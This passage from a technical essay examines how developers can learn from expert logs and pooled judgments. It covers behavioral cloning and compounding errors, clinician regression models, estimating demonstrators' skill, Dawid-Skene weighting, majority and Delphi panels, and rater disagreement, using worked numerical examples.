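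The study is a stronger argument against treating the average as correct. Many of the physicians explained at length why they varied their care, then looked at the department's chart and wanted to be closer to the middle. One wanted to be "perfectly average" on some measures, although nothing in the chart showed that the average physician was right. An agent scored on how closely its admission rate matched the department's would face the same pressure, and it could pass while admitting the wrong children as long as the rate matched. Sartori and colleagues suggest using aggregate data to find trends and then discussing individual patients with the physicians involved. A developer could likewise look for trends in a log, then discuss individual cases with an unusual practitioner before deciding that the practitioner is a bad example.

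### Questions to ask before using a field's logs

The answers may differ from task to task within the same job, so it is best to ask these questions about one type of decision at a time.

- Does anything that practitioners can observe beforehand predict how cases turn out? If a simple model built from past cases predicts no better than the overall average, either the log is missing the useful cues or there aren't any. Interviews about a few real cases can help to show which.
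- How soon do practitioners learn what happened, and do they learn it both when they acted and when they waited? An engineer who hears only about outages has no way to discover unnecessary restarts.
- Could the action itself produce the result that seems to justify it? If so, a high success rate in the log is weak evidence of skill, and the developer should look for similar cases in which nobody acted.
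- Would the same person make the same decision again? Fields differ greatly in this. Feldon, reporting Shanteau's work, gives a correlation of 0.98 between weather forecasters' repeated judgments of the same information, compared with 0.40 for stockbrokers.
- Who decided that these practitioners were experts, and what had they seen of the results? A supervisor who reviews failures knows more than one who reads well-written reports.
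- Was the practitioner looking for the best action or for one that would do? If a workable action was enough, an agent that chose a different workable action has not made a mistake.

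## Imitating logged behavior

A developer who decides that a log is worth following can use imitation learning to train an agent to reproduce it. In the simplest form, behavioral cloning, the developer collects examples of what practitioners saw and did, then fits a model that predicts the action from the situation. Nobody has to define a good action, which is much of the appeal. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which is easier to show than to specify.

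### Fitting the log, then acting

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, give the standard objective. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −(average of log π(*a* | *s*) over the log)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action the practitioner took, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the model gave that action.

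Suppose practitioners split four to one on a type of case, and the model gives probability *p* to the majority's action. Its average loss is −0.8 log *p* − 0.2 log(1 − *p*). This is lowest, at 0.50, when *p* is 0.8, compared with 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.93 when *p* is 0.99. With enough data, the model therefore learns how often practitioners chose each action, but not which practitioners were right.

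The agent still needs a rule for turning these probabilities into an action. It can sample, choosing the majority's action 80 percent of the time, which makes it behave like a practitioner drawn at random. Or it can always take the most likely action, which turns even a bare majority in the log into a fixed policy. A setting called temperature allows choices between these two. Each probability is raised to the power of 1/temperature, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a split of 80 to 20 becomes about 94 to 6, and near zero the agent almost always follows the majority.

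An agent that imitates logged behavior can either sample from the practitioners' actions or always take the most likely one. Both methods give the same result where practitioners agree. Where they split three to two, an agent that samples will choose different actions 48 percent of the time when given the same case twice, so the developer has built occasion noise into it. An agent that takes the most likely action is consistent, but it drops the minority's practice entirely, even if the minority was right or was serving people with different wishes.

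Numerical actions add another danger because some models predict the average action. A robot arm can often reach the same point with its elbow up or down. Averaging the two sets of joint angles can produce a position that misses the point and that no demonstrator used. Datres and colleagues found little disagreement of this kind in standard simulated robotics benchmarks, where predicting a single action remained competitive. Good results on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle a log in which practitioners disagree.

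### Scoring the hundred cases against a log

In the invented example of a hundred cases, five practitioners judged every case. Suppose instead that each case went to one of the five at random, and that an evaluator scores agents by how often they match the logged action.

An agent that always follows the majority matches the log in all 40 unanimous cases, in 80 percent of the 30 four-to-one cases and in 60 percent of the 30 three-to-two cases. That is 40 + 24 + 18 = 82 matches in 100 cases, or 82 percent. The table compares this agent with two others.

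| Agent | Matches the log | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Samples like a typical practitioner | 76% | 77.8% |
| Always follows the majority | 82% | 85% |
| Is right every time | 77.8% | 100% |

The perfect agent scores 4.2 points below the majority follower, even though it makes no mistakes and the majority follower makes 15. It matches the log only when the practitioner was also right, so its score equals the practitioners' average accuracy and falls as they make more mistakes.

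A bigger log would make the wrong ranking more likely. In a log of a hundred cases, the perfect agent would come out ahead by luck about one time in eight, but with thousands of similar cases, the wrong ranking becomes almost certain. Scoring agents by the loss formula would not help either, because an agent gets the best possible loss by reproducing the practitioners' split. An agent that put all its probability on the right action would have an infinite loss as soon as one practitioner made a mistake.

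Low agreement is still a useful warning. An agent that matched this log only 55 percent of the time would be acting very differently from the practitioners, and someone should find out how. But no agent can expect to match more than 82 percent of this log without knowing who handled each case. An evaluator cannot tell from the log alone whether an agent that scores 82 percent is better than one that scores 78 percent.

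### How errors build up over a long task

An agent that deals with a network outage takes many actions in a row, and each one affects what it sees next. This makes small errors more harmful than they look. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps in a 50-step task. If it recovers immediately each time, it averages 0.5 wrong steps per task. If its first mistake instead leaves it in a situation that no practitioner in the log ever faced, and it gets every later step wrong, the average is about 11 wrong steps, or about 37 in a 100-step task.

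The log is little help after the agent makes a mistake, because the practitioners didn't make the agent's mistakes and so never had to recover from them. *Physical AI* concludes that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the agent acts on its own.

How much imitation errors build up depends on the task. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), they seem to build up more mildly when the agent chooses among separate actions, as network engineers and physicians mostly do, than when it controls something continuous like a robot arm. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that in continuous control, a small imitation error can grow by a factor of up to 2^n over n steps. Action chunking, which means planning several actions at once, greatly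 lowers this bound if the model can imitate whole chunks well. Over 50 steps, chunks of 25 reduce the factor from about a quadrillion to 676. These are worst cases, and real robots usually do far better.

In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026), Park and Levine programmed simulated robot demonstrators to resemble people, with smooth movements, varied strategies and occasional mistakes. Agents that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely on two tasks, even with effectively unlimited demonstrations. Agents that committed to 25 steps at a time, or half a second, did much better. One likely reason is that a person's next movement depends on the plan they are following, which the current situation may not reveal. Similarly, an engineer halfway through moving traffic to a backup line will act differently from a colleague who is about to restart the router, though both may be looking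 at the same screen.

Park and Levine also found that loss on unseen demonstrations, the usual check on training, can be misleading. Their agents kept improving at the tasks long after this loss had begun to rise, so a developer who stopped training when it was lowest would have ended up with a substantially worse agent.

The standard remedy for compounding errors is DAgger, short for data aggregation. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, the developer lets the agent act, asks an expert what the right action would have been in each situation the agent reached, adds the answers to the training data and retrains the agent. The expert's answers cover the situations missing from the log. But if a different engineer answers each time, the answers will contain the same disagreements as the log.

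More data may not be enough either. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggests, based on a comparison of its results with earlier ones, that errors build up mainly because the model cannot represent what the expert does, and less because examples are scarce. A log that omits the cues behind an action, like the one from the burning house, could cause the same problem.

### Clinicians and their regression models

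A copy of a practitioner can outperform the practitioner, because copying can remove noise. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. The clinicians were trying to predict each patient's diagnosis, which was clearly either psychosis or neurosis.

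For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the clinician's ratings from the 11 scores. The regressions never used the true diagnoses. Goldberg then checked how well the clinicians and the regressions predicted them.

| Prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Typical clinician's model | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
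| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model | 0.43 |
| Best linear formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The model did better than its own clinician in 86 percent of the pairs. The figure was the same when Goldberg built the models from half of the cases and tested them on the other half, and it fell only to 72 percent when he built them from a tenth.

Goldberg also derived a formula for the model's advantage, which is the difference between the two correlations:

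advantage = *G* × *R*ₑ × (1 − *R*ₛ) − *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*R*ₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnosis, and *R*ₛ is how well the formula that models the clinician predicts the clinician's ratings. *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. *C* is the correlation between their errors, and it measures whether the clinician knew something that the formulas miss.

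For the typical clinician, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ 0.46, *R*ₛ 0.77 and *C* 0.08. The model gained about 0.07 by applying the clinician's own rule consistently and lost about 0.05 by discarding useful judgment that a linear rule can't capture, so the net gain was small. At one of the seven hospitals and clinics that supplied the patients, *C* was 0.19, and the typical clinician beat the model, 0.20 to 0.13. So a simple copy is a poor choice when practitioners use complicated patterns well or can see things the log leaves out.

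Kahneman and Klein call noise the only plausible explanation for Goldberg's result, and they cite a 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth that found the effect in many other studies. Noise probably explains most of the result. But a linear model also discards any complicated rule that a clinician applied consistently and wrongly, and Goldberg's calculation can't separate that from noise.

Modeling the average of all 29 clinicians brought no improvement, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise. The correlation was 0.35 before modeling and 0.33 after. The method also can't correct a mistake that the clinicians share. If they all give too much weight to the same questionnaire score, their models will too. Cronbach and Gleser had warned of this in a 1965 book that Goldberg quotes.

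### Chess players and the majority vote

A single model trained on many people can remove noise in a similar way. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in online chess games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and another up to 1500. The models had no information about the players' ratings or which moves were good.

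At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder. If they blunder in different ways, the most common move in a position is usually decent. The improvement in the chance of winning averaged only about 2 percentage points and was concentrated in a few positions where it mattered a lot.

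Zhang and colleagues also proved that sampling at the normal temperature cannot produce this effect when every expert is equally likely to handle every case. The sampling agent's expected result is then the average of the experts' results, which can't exceed the best expert's result. In the hundred cases, the sampling agent is right 77.8 percent of the time, the same as the average practitioner. Following the majority raises this to 85 percent, because the agent gains 12.6 correct actions in cases where the majority is right and loses 5.4 in cases where the majority is wrong.

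Even 85 percent might not beat the best of the five practitioners. Given the vote counts, one of them could have been right in all hundred cases and outvoted in 15.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues think the reason is a lack of variety in those players' games. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. In positions common enough to compare, the stronger group's play did vary less. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, since most middle-game positions occur only once. It also suggests that imitation improves most on careless practitioners and least on good ones, who may share their remaining errors.

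### Specialists who know different things

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can outperform everyone it learned from. To test each one, they invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who knew some of the facts and were wrong about others, and trained language models on what these experts wrote.

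The chess result was an example of *denoising*. Each simulated expert knew a random 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80 percent of questions correctly at zero temperature, but at the normal temperature its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The improvement depends on errors being spread across many wrong answers, so that even though only a fifth of the experts gave the right answer, fewer gave any particular wrong one. Practitioners who choose between restarting and waiting have only one wrong answer, so their errors can't be spread out this way. If most of them are wrong about a type of case, lowering the temperature makes the agent wrong every time.

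*Selection* can work even when most people share a misconception, as long as those who know better produce most of the data on that subject. Suppose Ann is right about 90 percent of hardware faults and 50 percent of software faults, Ben is the reverse, and both kinds of fault are equally common. Given every case, either would be right 70 percent of the time. If each handles 80 percent of the faults in their own specialty, 82 percent of the logged actions will be right, and an agent that samples from the log will outperform both. If the cases are assigned at random, the agent will be right 70 percent of the time, the same as Ann and Ben.

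In Abreu and colleagues' simulation, the models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they strongly tended to write about what they knew. Sending cases to specialists therefore leaves a better log to imitate, although it makes practitioners' skill harder to compare.

*Generalization* means combining what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. For example, one expert might know where a person was born and another what language people speak there. Generalization was much harder. A model trained on 80,000 examples that each combined facts known to a single expert got 34 percent right when the facts came from different experts, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing method. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised its accuracy to over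 60 percent.

These experiments used fictional facts and simulated experts, so the percentages are weak evidence about any real profession. The conditions for outperforming the experts are more useful. Before expecting an agent to do better than the practitioners it imitates, a developer should have some evidence that their mistakes differ, or that cases tend to go to practitioners who are good at them. The school doctors who recommended tonsillectomies met neither condition, because they shared a theory and had no known specialists among them.

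### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

If the log records who took each action, a developer can try to work out which practitioners are more skilled and learn mostly from them. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, fit the agent's policy and the demonstrators' skill at the same time. They assume that a demonstrator with skill ρ, between 0 and 1, acts like this:

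probability of an action = ρ × (its probability under the best policy) + (1 − ρ) / (number of possible actions)

When there are two possible actions, someone with a skill of 0.9 takes the right one 95 percent of the time, and someone with a skill of 0 chooses at random. The best policy and each person's skill are unknown, so the algorithm searches for the combination that makes the log most probable. This gives less influence to people whose actions look random. A fuller version lets skill vary with the situation, so one person can be good at hardware and another at software.

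In one simulated game, nine of ten demonstrators acted almost entirely at random. Ordinary behavioral cloning scored 0.18 out of 1, and the new method scored 0.91. The gains were smaller with real people. In one task, six people of differing ability steered a robot arm to place a nut on a rod. The new method raised average success across different mixes of their data from 61.6 to 66.4 percent, but it made no difference when everyone's data was included. On chess endgames, the method ranked five groups of players in the correct order, though its estimates for the top two differed by only 0.0001.

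The method's central assumption is that mistakes are random. A practitioner who consistently does the wrong thing doesn't fit the formula, and if most practitioners share a habit, the computer will treat that habit as the best policy. The method would also not easily find the practitioner who might have been right in all hundred cases, because that person would agree with the majority 85 times and the other four would do so about 81 times on average. The mathematical analysis also assumes that every demonstrator sometimes faces every situation, which Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in practice.

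Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, allow for mistakes that follow a pattern. They model every demonstrator as mixing the same good policy with the same bad one in different proportions, and train a classifier to predict which demonstrator took each action. Suppose 90 percent of Ann's actions and 10 percent of Ben's come from the good policy, and each contributes half of the log. An action typical of the good policy is then nine times as likely to be Ann's, so the classifier's prediction is also evidence about whether the action was good.

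The same data would arise if Ann were the bad engineer and Ben the good one, so the log can't show which is which. An expert therefore checks a few actions, and the method reverses all its labels if they are backward. Pan and colleagues used five checks and found that one check worked about as well. This is a practical case of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, in which behavior alone can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

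After scoring the logged actions, the method lets an agent practice in a simulator, with the scores as its reward. On four simulated robots, the agents did far better than those trained by ordinary behavioral cloning or by the 2022 method. When the demonstrators' true skill ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the method's estimates of it were off by less than 0.004 on average. When it ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, the method overestimated it. For one walking robot, the method estimated that the worst demonstrator was good 18 percent of the time, when the true figure was 5 percent, and more than half of the actions it first labeled good were bad. It still ranked the demonstrators correctly, and practice in the simulator corrected most of the labels.

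These tests favored the method. Pan and colleagues built the data by mixing one good policy with one bad one, exactly as their model assumes. They also set the share of actions to treat as good to the true share, which a developer with a real log wouldn't know. For one robot in the low-skill test, the true share was 10 percent, and using 20 percent instead cut the reward from 5,932 to 1,757. Using 5 percent did almost no harm, so a low guess is safer than a high one.

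The greater difficulty is that real practitioners differ in more than skill. If Ann works nights and Ben works days, a classifier can tell them apart by the kind of fault they handle, and the method may treat a typical night fault as a sign of good work. If Ann restarts routers early because she worries more about outages, the method may label early restarts as good or bad depending on which few actions the expert happened to check. Before using such a method, a developer should compare the practitioners' cases and check whether their thresholds differ. Using the estimates to decide whose work to review more closely is safer than using them to discard anyone's actions. If the log records how cases turned out, those outcomes would be better evidence of skill.

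### Actions that the agent never took

All of these methods assume that the person or agent named in the log took the recorded action. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found that this assumption was often false in a public archive of AI agents' work. The records come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests of agents changing flight reservations for simulated customers.

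The test software adds every action to a list. To grade the agent, it resets the reservation database, carries out the correct actions, and compares the result with the agent's. The software added those actions to the same list, and the leaderboard stored the whole list as the agent's own work. Liu found the grader's actions in 68 percent of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls but was credited with the complete correct solution.

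An agent trained on such records would learn partly from the answer key, and an evaluator who compared another agent with them would be measuring agreement with the grader. Cutting off the end of each record would not remove every copy of the answer key, because some of the grader's actions were in the middle.

Success labels can be wrong too. One of the agents often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger grading, so only 51 percent of its attempts were graded, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded those by the same rules, the agent's success rate on the tasks that used the database rose from 30 to 43 percent. A developer who trained only on the records labeled successful would have discarded some successful attempts.

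The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added warnings, but as of early November 2026 they had not changed the archived records. Liu recommends labeling every recorded action with its source. Logs of human work need the same labels, because a script may restart a router under an engineer's account, or a supervisor may correct an entry afterward.

A developer can check an existing log by replaying the recorded actions from the recorded starting point and seeing whether they lead to the recorded result. In the airline archive, they did for 70 percent of the records with at least two substantive actions in the correct solution, and for 92 percent once Liu had removed the grader's actions. A live network can't be replayed as exactly, but a developer can compare a sample of log entries with the routers' command histories before training on the log.

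## Pooling expert judgments into one answer

A developer can ask several experts to judge the same case and combine their answers into a single evaluation target, instead of copying what one practitioner did in each case. An imitating agent that always takes the most common action does something similar, since it follows the majority across similar cases. Pooling within a case requires several judgments of that case, which most logs don't contain, so the developer usually has to collect them.

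### Majority voting

The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote, in which every judge counts equally. Suppose five judges are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated. The chance that at least three of them are right is

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.84

The terms are the chances that exactly five, four and three judges are right.

Voting reduces accuracy if the judges are usually wrong. When five judges are each right 40 percent of the time and err independently, the majority is right only 32 percent of the time. Voting also doesn't help if the judges all make the same errors, because if each judge is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is too.

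Most real panels probably fall in between. Suppose a misleading sign leads every judge to the wrong answer in 20 percent of cases, and each judge is independently right in 87.5 percent of the rest. Each judge is still right 70 percent of the time overall, but a panel of five now reaches only 79 percent, and no panel, however large, can exceed 80 percent.

In the invented example of a hundred cases, a typical practitioner is right in 77.8 and the majority in 85, so a perfect agent would lose 15 points when scored against the majority label. If five practitioners with the typical practitioner's accuracy made unrelated errors, their majority would be right in about 92 cases, so shared errors make the majority wrong in about 7 more. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) measured the same kind of loss in an experiment on cancer diagnosis. Participants without AI help were right 67.8 percent of the time on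 average. The majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 75.6 percent of the time, but committees that the researchers assembled from the participants' answers were right only 70.5 percent of the time. Shared errors removed about two-thirds of the expected gain.

The same problem affects developers who use several language models as judges. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) point out that such models share training data, designs and prompts, and therefore make some of the same mistakes. They proved that even when every judge does better than chance, a method that treats the judges as independent can keep making a fixed share of errors no matter how many judges are added. Their method estimates which judges tend to vote together and gives their agreement less weight,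 and it did better than the standard methods in tests with six models. For human panels, a simpler precaution is to recruit people who trained in different places.

A majority vote also sets a threshold, often one that nobody chose. If missing a cancer is much worse than calling back a healthy woman, two votes out of five may be enough to justify more tests. This is called a quorum rule. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) applied majority and quorum rules to radiologists' independent readings of mammograms, and both did better than single radiologists.

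### Weighting judges by their estimated errors

Giving better judges more weight seems sensible, but it requires knowing who they are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the judges' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They developed the method for patient records, and it works like this:

1. Guess the answers. If three of five judges say "act now", start with a 60 percent chance that acting is right.
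2. Treat those guesses as the truth, and estimate how common each right answer is. Also estimate how often each judge says "act now" when acting is right, and how often when waiting is right.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the chance of each answer in every case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, each possible answer gets a score:

score = how common the answer is × how often judge 1 would vote this way if it were right × the same for every other judge

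Suppose a judge with 90 percent accuracy says "act now" and two judges with 60 percent accuracy say "wait". If each answer is right equally often, "act now" scores 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and "wait" scores 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The odds are 4 to 1 for "act now", although most of the judges said "wait". It would take six of the weaker judges to outweigh the stronger one. But if waiting were right in four cases out of five, the odds with the original three judges would be even.

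The method also allows for judges who err mostly in one direction. Suppose an engineer restarts 95 percent of failing routers and 50 percent of healthy ones. Her vote to restart multiplies the odds that a router is failing by only 1.9, but her vote to wait divides them by 10. A majority vote would give both votes equal weight. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators who missed real matches more often than they reported false ones. With three annotators per item, the Dawid-Skene method recovered 88.1 percent of the right labels, compared with 79.4 percent for majority voting. The test favored Dawid-Skene because the simulated annotators had fixed error rates, as the method assumes, and because two of the twelve were worse than chance.

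### What the method assumes

The method assumes that each case has one right answer, so it treats a difference in values as error. Correcting for an engineer who restarts on weak evidence is reasonable when the question is whether a router is about to fail, but when the question is whether to restart it, the same correction overrules her view of how bad an outage is. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) warns that models with this assumption lose information about how people disagree, which a plain vote count keeps.

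It also assumes that judges' errors are unrelated among cases with the same right answer, which is why step 3 multiplies. Two judges who learned the same mistake will make it together, and the method will rate both as more accurate than they are. The basic version ignores how hard each case is, though *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension that estimates difficulty.

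Finally, the judges must usually be right, because votes alone can't show which judges are good. The software in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) therefore starts with a weak prior assumption that judges are right 60 percent of the time. This assumption also makes the software less likely to estimate that a judge never errs, as the original procedure often does.

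All of this rests on agreement being a sign of accuracy. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, worked out when it is. For a choice between two answers, a judge with accuracy *p* and a colleague with accuracy *q* should agree this often:

agreement = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

If a colleague is right 70 percent of the time, a judge who is right 90 percent of the time will agree with them in 66 percent of cases, and a judge who is right 60 percent of the time will agree in 54 percent. If the colleague is right only 40 percent of the time, those figures fall to 42 and 48 percent, so the better judge looks worse when measured by agreement.

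Kurvers and colleagues tested whether people who agree more with others are also more accurate, using four sets of judgments with known answers. The rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.56 for radiologists reading mammograms, and 0.83 or 0.84 for dermatologists, political forecasters and people guessing which of two cities was larger. Twenty to thirty decisions per person were enough to identify the stronger judges. But the relationship disappeared in cases where the majority was wrong, which is where a better judge would be most useful.

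The method can reward conformity in this way. Suppose again that one practitioner is right in all hundred cases but colleagues outvote that person in 15 of them. That person then agrees with the majority only slightly more often than the others do. Suppose also that the method treats its first guesses as certain and both kinds of error alike. When the best practitioner is in the minority of a three-to-two split, the weighted odds still favor the majority by more than 3 to 1. No answer changes, so the method stops and records the best practitioner as wrong 15 times. If outcomes have settled some of the cases, the developer should hold those answers fixed when running the method, because the outcomes are the only evidence that could reveal the mistake.

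### Studies of pooled diagnoses

Most of the evidence that pooling experts' judgments works comes from medicine. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, a website where physicians and medical students practice diagnosis. Each of the 2,069 users worked alone and ranked the possible diagnoses. The researchers combined the lists by giving a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third of a point for each third place, and so on.

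For example, suppose a diagnosis gets 1 point from each doctor who lists it first and half a point from each who lists it second. Three doctors list pneumonia then asthma, bronchitis then pneumonia, and asthma then pneumonia. Pneumonia ranks first with 2 points, ahead of asthma with 1.5 and bronchitis with 1, although only one doctor listed it first.

An answer counted as correct if its top three diagnoses included the right one. Individuals were correct 62.5 percent of the time, groups of two about 75 percent and groups of nine 85.6 percent. On 166 cases that belonged to a particular specialty, individual specialists in that field were correct 66.3 percent of the time, while groups of nine with nobody from that field were correct 85.5 percent of the time.

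The scoring probably favored the groups, because an individual could submit only one diagnosis while a combined list would usually have three. But groups of nine still led by 19.7 points when the researchers counted only first choices. A stronger reservation is that these were teaching cases and nearly 80 percent of the users were students or trainees. Open-ended diagnosis also has many possible wrong answers, so pooling choices between two actions will probably bring a smaller gain.

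A pooled answer can also be less accurate than the best member's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* describes a study, led by Ralf Kurvers, of more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by more than 140 doctors. Groups could outperform their best doctor only when the members were similarly accurate. The three judges in the worked case differ too much in accuracy for a majority vote to help. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the best judge. A correctly weighted vote would always match the best judge's answer.

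Even when pooling does not beat the best expert, it makes the target depend less on which experts were available. In *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues found that pooling five experts' judgments reduced variation in sensitivity (the share of real cases that a judge catches) by 52 percent in breast cancer, 54 percent in skin cancer and 41 percent in fingerprint analysis.

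A panel can also include AI systems. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians, covering 2,133 written cases, with those of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They weighted each model, and the physicians as a group, by accuracy on a separate portion of the cases. Mixed groups generally did better than physicians alone or models alone. Adding a single physician to any of the models improved accuracy, although most of the models were more accurate than the average physician.

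This is because physicians and models made different mistakes. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model, and in 30 to 38 percent of those cases an individual physician had listed it. The models were more likely to share a wrong answer with one another than with a physician. All five models are now well out of date, and the best of them gained least from physicians' help, so the benefit may be smaller with current models. The cases came from the website that Barnett and colleagues used, which two of the researchers had founded.

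### Discussion, Delphi rounds and adjudicators

Independent votes leave out the reasons behind them. An engineer who knows that a router is only a backup may lose the vote to four colleagues who don't. In a discussion, she could tell them. But a discussion also lets a senior colleague's mistake spread to everyone else, so their errors are no longer independent.

The Delphi method is meant to keep the exchange of reasons while reducing the influence of status. Experts answer privately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and arguments, then answer again, often for several rounds. Panels that rate whether medical treatments are appropriate use a similar process. Anonymity can't stop people from moving toward the group's middle answer just because it is in the middle, as some of the emergency physicians wanted to do when they saw their department's chart.

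If a three-to-two split becomes unanimous after discussion, the agreement rate rises from 60 to 100 percent, but the evidence may be no better. A developer should keep the first-round votes and ask anyone who switched why they did. An expert who says "I didn't know it was a backup" has a good reason for switching, but one who says "everyone else said restart" does not.

In another common arrangement, two judges answer independently and a third person, the adjudicator, settles any disagreement. The adjudicator's verdict is one more opinion, so when there are only two possible answers, the result is the same as a majority vote among all three. If the three judges are independent and each right 70 percent of the time, both procedures are right about 78 percent of the time. Adjudication just saves work, since the third judge is needed in only 42 percent of cases.

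A better adjudicator improves the final answers only where the first two judges disagree. If the adjudicator is right 90 percent of the time, about 87 percent of the final answers are right, which is worse than the adjudicator would do alone. This is because the first two judges agree on the wrong answer in 9 percent of cases, and nobody checks those. The adjudicator should therefore also review a sample of the agreed cases, without seeing the earlier answers.

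With any of these procedures, the panel has to decide what to vote on. Suppose three engineers agree that a restart is right only if the router is failing and its traffic can move elsewhere.

| Engineer | Is it failing? | Can the traffic move? | Restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer is consistent, but each condition for a restart gets a majority and the restart itself does not. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. One advantage of voting on the facts and then applying the rule is that someone can later check whether the router was failing. This method works less well if the engineers have good reasons that the rule omits.

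### When judges use different standards

Voting and weighting make sense only if the judges are answering the same question. In Jafari, Rust and colleagues' *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented mental-health messages. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, after 90 minutes of training and practice with the scale. Agreement was poor on every factor. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in single scores that reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

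Agreement was lowest on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of what an AI can do. Jafari and colleagues take the low agreement to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, others scored low. But psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A scored 4. If C's scores had been unrelated to A's, about 157 of those 170 would still have been 2s. The scores show that A and C applied different standards, and there is little sign that C ranked the replies in the opposite order.

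The interviews support this. C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both standards are coherent, and a psychiatrist could defend either.

Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which is neither psychiatrist's judgment. Averaging also doesn't give their standards equal influence. The average ranks the replies that C scored 2 exactly as A did, so an agent trained on that ranking would learn nothing about C's standard. An average can be worse than either opinion when the experts are choosing an action. If one engineer would restart a router at 6 a.m. and another at 10 p.m. because the network is quiet at both times, the average is 2 p.m., when the network is busy.

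A larger panel would not solve this. By the usual formula, averaging ratings from about 32 psychiatrists would raise the reliability of the boundaries score to 0.75, which researchers conventionally call excellent. Another 32 psychiatrists would then produce a similar average, but that average might still not match any individual psychiatrist's standard.

The evidence is weaker for the other factors. Each psychiatrist scored each reply once, so occasion noise could explain some of the disagreement. In one place the paper also describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but in another it describes higher scores on the harm factors as meaning more harm. It is therefore hard to tell whether C, who gave the highest harm scores, thought the replies were unusually dangerous or unusually safe.

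Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or an adjudicator would help, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible standard. A developer could instead ask two separate questions: whether the reply says that it comes from an AI and not a professional, and whether it suggests professional help. A and C would probably agree on both answers, so pooling them would be reasonable. Someone then has to decide openly whether the agent must always give the reminder.

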